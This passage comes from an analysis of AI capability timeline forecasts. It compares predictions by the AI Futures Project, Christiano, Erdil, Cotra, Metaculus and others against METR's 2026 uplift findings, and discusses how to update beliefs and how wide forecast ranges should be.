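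When an event happens that a model gave a 4% chance, confidence in the model should fall. Suppose a reader was 90% sure in August that the model captured the main forces, and thought a result like METR's would have a 40% chance if it didn't. The joint probability of the result and the model capturing those forces is 0.9 × 4%, or 3.6%, compared with 0.1 × 40%, or 4%, for the result and the model missing them. The reader should now be a little under 50% sure that the model captured the main forces.

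Filtering can't make that correction because it only selects the model's own futures that fit the new evidence. It therefore relies on the model being right and places the world in the model's fast tail. Most of the remaining futures combine unusual values, and if the real cause is something the model leaves out, their predictions for 2027 are of little use. Lifland and colleagues describe their search for what went wrong as highly preliminary and say it reached no strong conclusion.

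The 1.7x figure may also be too high. At the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution is only about 1.24x, which would have been much less unlikely under the model. So the update is a better reason to take very early dates seriously than to treat February or any other month as the likely one.

### What other forecasters expect

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Speaking for himself in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He means systems much better than humans at almost everything. In lectures that month, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said there is no quantitative model or comparable past event from which to calculate the risk of AI taking over.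 Any number, he said, is someone's subjective opinion, which is surely true of his one-in-three estimate too.

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, sees a 10–20% chance that within the next three years a feedback loop will be strong enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, about five years earlier than the forecast he made in 2025 for remote work, if the two forecasts refer to the same milestone. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

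Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted both conversations, writes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030. He had long argued that models learn too poorly on the job to replace workers. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he was persuaded by the argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and broad knowledge took AI from failing at addition to solving famous problems in about three years.

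The same article presents the sceptics' case. Besides Naam's point about short horizons, it cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Large groups of forecasters give much later dates than the people in these interviews. The table covers both.

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
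|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR; TED-AI | probably 2027; 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | by 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | median 2040 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI; first general AI | August 2028; October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
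| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task; every occupation | 2042; 2098 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is easy to misread as the year by which its experts see an even chance. Their median chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists is 80%, and half of that is 40%, so they see roughly a 40% chance by 2050. (The calculation is approximate, because a panel's medians don't combine exactly.)

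### Definitions, evidence and method

Different definitions explain part of the spread in forecasts. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed put two similar milestones 56 years apart, and Metaculus forecasters put two kinds of general AI about four years apart. The superhuman AI researcher milestone covers only one field, so it should come before AI that does every job.

But definitions can't explain why the AI Futures Project's date is more than 20 years earlier than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, because the earlier date is for the harder milestone. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything, while the institute's AGI only has to beat the 90th-percentile professional.

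Some of that gap comes from differences in the evidence available when people answered. AI Impacts' researchers answered in December 2024, before METR had published its first time horizons, and the institute's experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland says the report moved his median for SAR from about 2030 to 2027. If the institute's experts also moved their median three years earlier, it would still be 2047.

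Most of the remaining disagreement seems to come from method, especially from how much each forecaster trusts the feedback loop. Erdil and Kokotajlo had seen the same public evidence when they took part in the same conversation, yet one gave a probability at least two and a half times the other's. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that AI progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating through many tenfold gains. Forecasters who extend current trends and let AI speed them up get dates within a few years, while those who start from how slowly most technologies have changed the economy get dates decades away.

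Someone who can't decide between Erdil and Kokotajlo could average their probabilities. With 15% for Erdil and 55% for Kokotajlo, the average is 35%. That means a 35% chance of a very fast few years and a 65% chance of nothing like them, not a prediction of a moderate explosion.

The number of alarmed forecasters is a poor basis for choosing the weights. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world of non-profits in which many people know one another, and names METR's report as the most influential new evidence. If ten of them change their forecast dates after reading the same redacted report, that is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The article also notes that even in this community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

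### How AI 2027 has done

In its first grading of the scenario, covering predictions for 2025, the AI Futures Project found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average relied mostly on benchmark scores and data-centre construction. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, the uplift AI gave researchers was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, and company revenue was 80%. A member of the group replied that revenue had since risen above the prediction. In August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70–90%.

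If METR's estimate is right, AI's speed-up of research, the measure that had lagged furthest behind the scenario, is now ahead of it. In the scenario, the speed-up doesn't reach 1.7 times until about April 2027, five months after METR's report. But Naam's figures for horizons on real research tasks fall far short of the scenario's. So AI seems to be helping researchers about as much as in the scenario, but to be much worse at working alone.

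The forecasters' dates have moved back and forth. Around the turn of 2026 they published a new model with superintelligence in 2034, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario and that his date was around 2030. Ten months later he thought 2027 more likely than not for fully automated AI research. In less than two years, his date moved about two years later and then about three years earlier, though it didn't always refer to the same milestone.

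The physicist and blogger titotal warned in 2025, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, that the scenario's models deserved little trust. titotal wanted either a strong conceptual justification or a test against existing data, and thought the models had neither. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that it had never asked anyone to trust the model completely and had used other evidence too.

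The swings since then support titotal's view of the model's reliability. But titotal declined to offer an alternative, arguing that precise yearly forecasts would only reinforce overconfidence, so there is no competing forecast to score. When an explicit model's forecast is wrong, its developers can at least see where to look for the mistake.

### Forecasts that came in too slow

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, publishes forecasts precise enough to score. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Five weeks later, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. She wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that, with ten months left in the year, she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks.

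Her forecast was careful but too low. She assumed two doublings a year, which takes five hours to 20, and added a little for a possible speed-up. She also counted from January, although Opus 4.5 had come out in late November, so she left out a month of growth. METR's doubling time of 118 days since 2024 would have given about 43 hours by December, and the 3.5-month doubling time for 2025 alone would have given 54. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the past year than from the past seven.

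GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours in September, the top of her range. A result above the 80th percentile should happen one time in five, so one miss doesn't prove overconfidence. In February she had replaced the forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours. That may be too high, because horizons growing at the recent rate from Astra's 40 hours would reach about 80 hours by the end of December. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated in 2026, meaning that firing every human on the technical staff would slow progress by only 25%. OpenAI still described people as central to its research in November, which fits a 10% forecast well.

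A much older forecast by Cotra erred in the same direction. Her 2020 model, Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation AGI would need by comparing it with biological brains and evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, in 2023 Tom Davidson added AI's effect on AI research to the model, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043, and even 2043 now seems late.

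The models predicted computing costs and spending fairly well, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the real figure was closer to 200%. Over five years, 30% growth gives a 3.7-fold gain and 200% gives a 243-fold gain, so this one error made the accuracy of the other inputs nearly irrelevant.

People close to the industry also underestimated 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report, and Mowshowitz thinks anyone the report shocked should have updated their views months earlier. In September, Naam had cited the lack of any acceleration as one reason for doubt. The public data supported him then, but METR has since found acceleration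 by looking at unreleased models, so that reason no longer holds.

Panels have made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a 2025 METR pilot panel, experts and superforecasters gave median probabilities of only 20.5% and 18%, respectively, for a threefold acceleration, even assuming that tests showed AI beating human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is now a 1.9-fold acceleration, well short of threefold. But nobody has shown AI passing such a test, so some of the acceleration came before the result the panel was asked to assume.

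### Forecasts that came in too fast

In the spring of 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in about two years. By July 2026, they had moved the date to August 2028. Over the same three years, their date for the first general AI barely changed and was still in the early 2030s. AI improved a great deal in that time, but the question on weakly general AI stays open until a single system has passed all four of its tests, so a forecaster can be right about what AI will be able to do and still get the date wrong.

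The scenario's early uplift figure was a similar miss. Forecasts that were too fast mostly concerned what AI does when people use it or under formal rules, while forecasts that were too slow mostly concerned scores on tasks that a program can check. The forecast that AI will reason better than people in general includes a lot of work that no program can check. Past underestimates of benchmark scores are therefore a good reason to expect earlier dates for mathematics and code, but a weaker reason to expect them for law or management.

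### How wide a forecast should be

Errors in forecast dates grow with how far ahead the forecast looks, so it makes sense to measure the width of a forecast's range as a ratio. Kokotajlo's August forecast had a median wait of 15 months, with a 10% point a third as long and a 90% point about three times as long. Lifland's 90% point was 13 times his median wait. His median for SAR then fell from more than three years away to about one year away after a single report, so a range from a third of the median wait to three times the median wait looks like the narrowest a forecaster should use.

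Suppose someone's median forecast in December 2026 is that AI will reason better than people in general by the end of 2029, three years away. If their range runs from a third of that wait to three times it, they should put a 10% chance on this happening by the end of 2027 and another 10% on it happening after 2035. If the possible waits follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance is about 32% by the end of 2028 and about 72% by the end of 2031. Anyone who thinks current methods might never produce good judgment should move some probability from all these dates to never.

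A wide range of dates doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the next few months. Lifland's range for the automated coder ran from 2027 to 2070, yet the group's model assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up that METR reported three months later. Forecasters therefore learn more from publishing ranges for quantities that somebody will measure within a year, as Cotra did, than from defending a distant date that nobody can score yet.

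The width of the forecasts also matters for planning. Mowshowitz writes that a plan is not good if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. titotal, who disagrees with the AI Futures Project about almost everything else, also recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.
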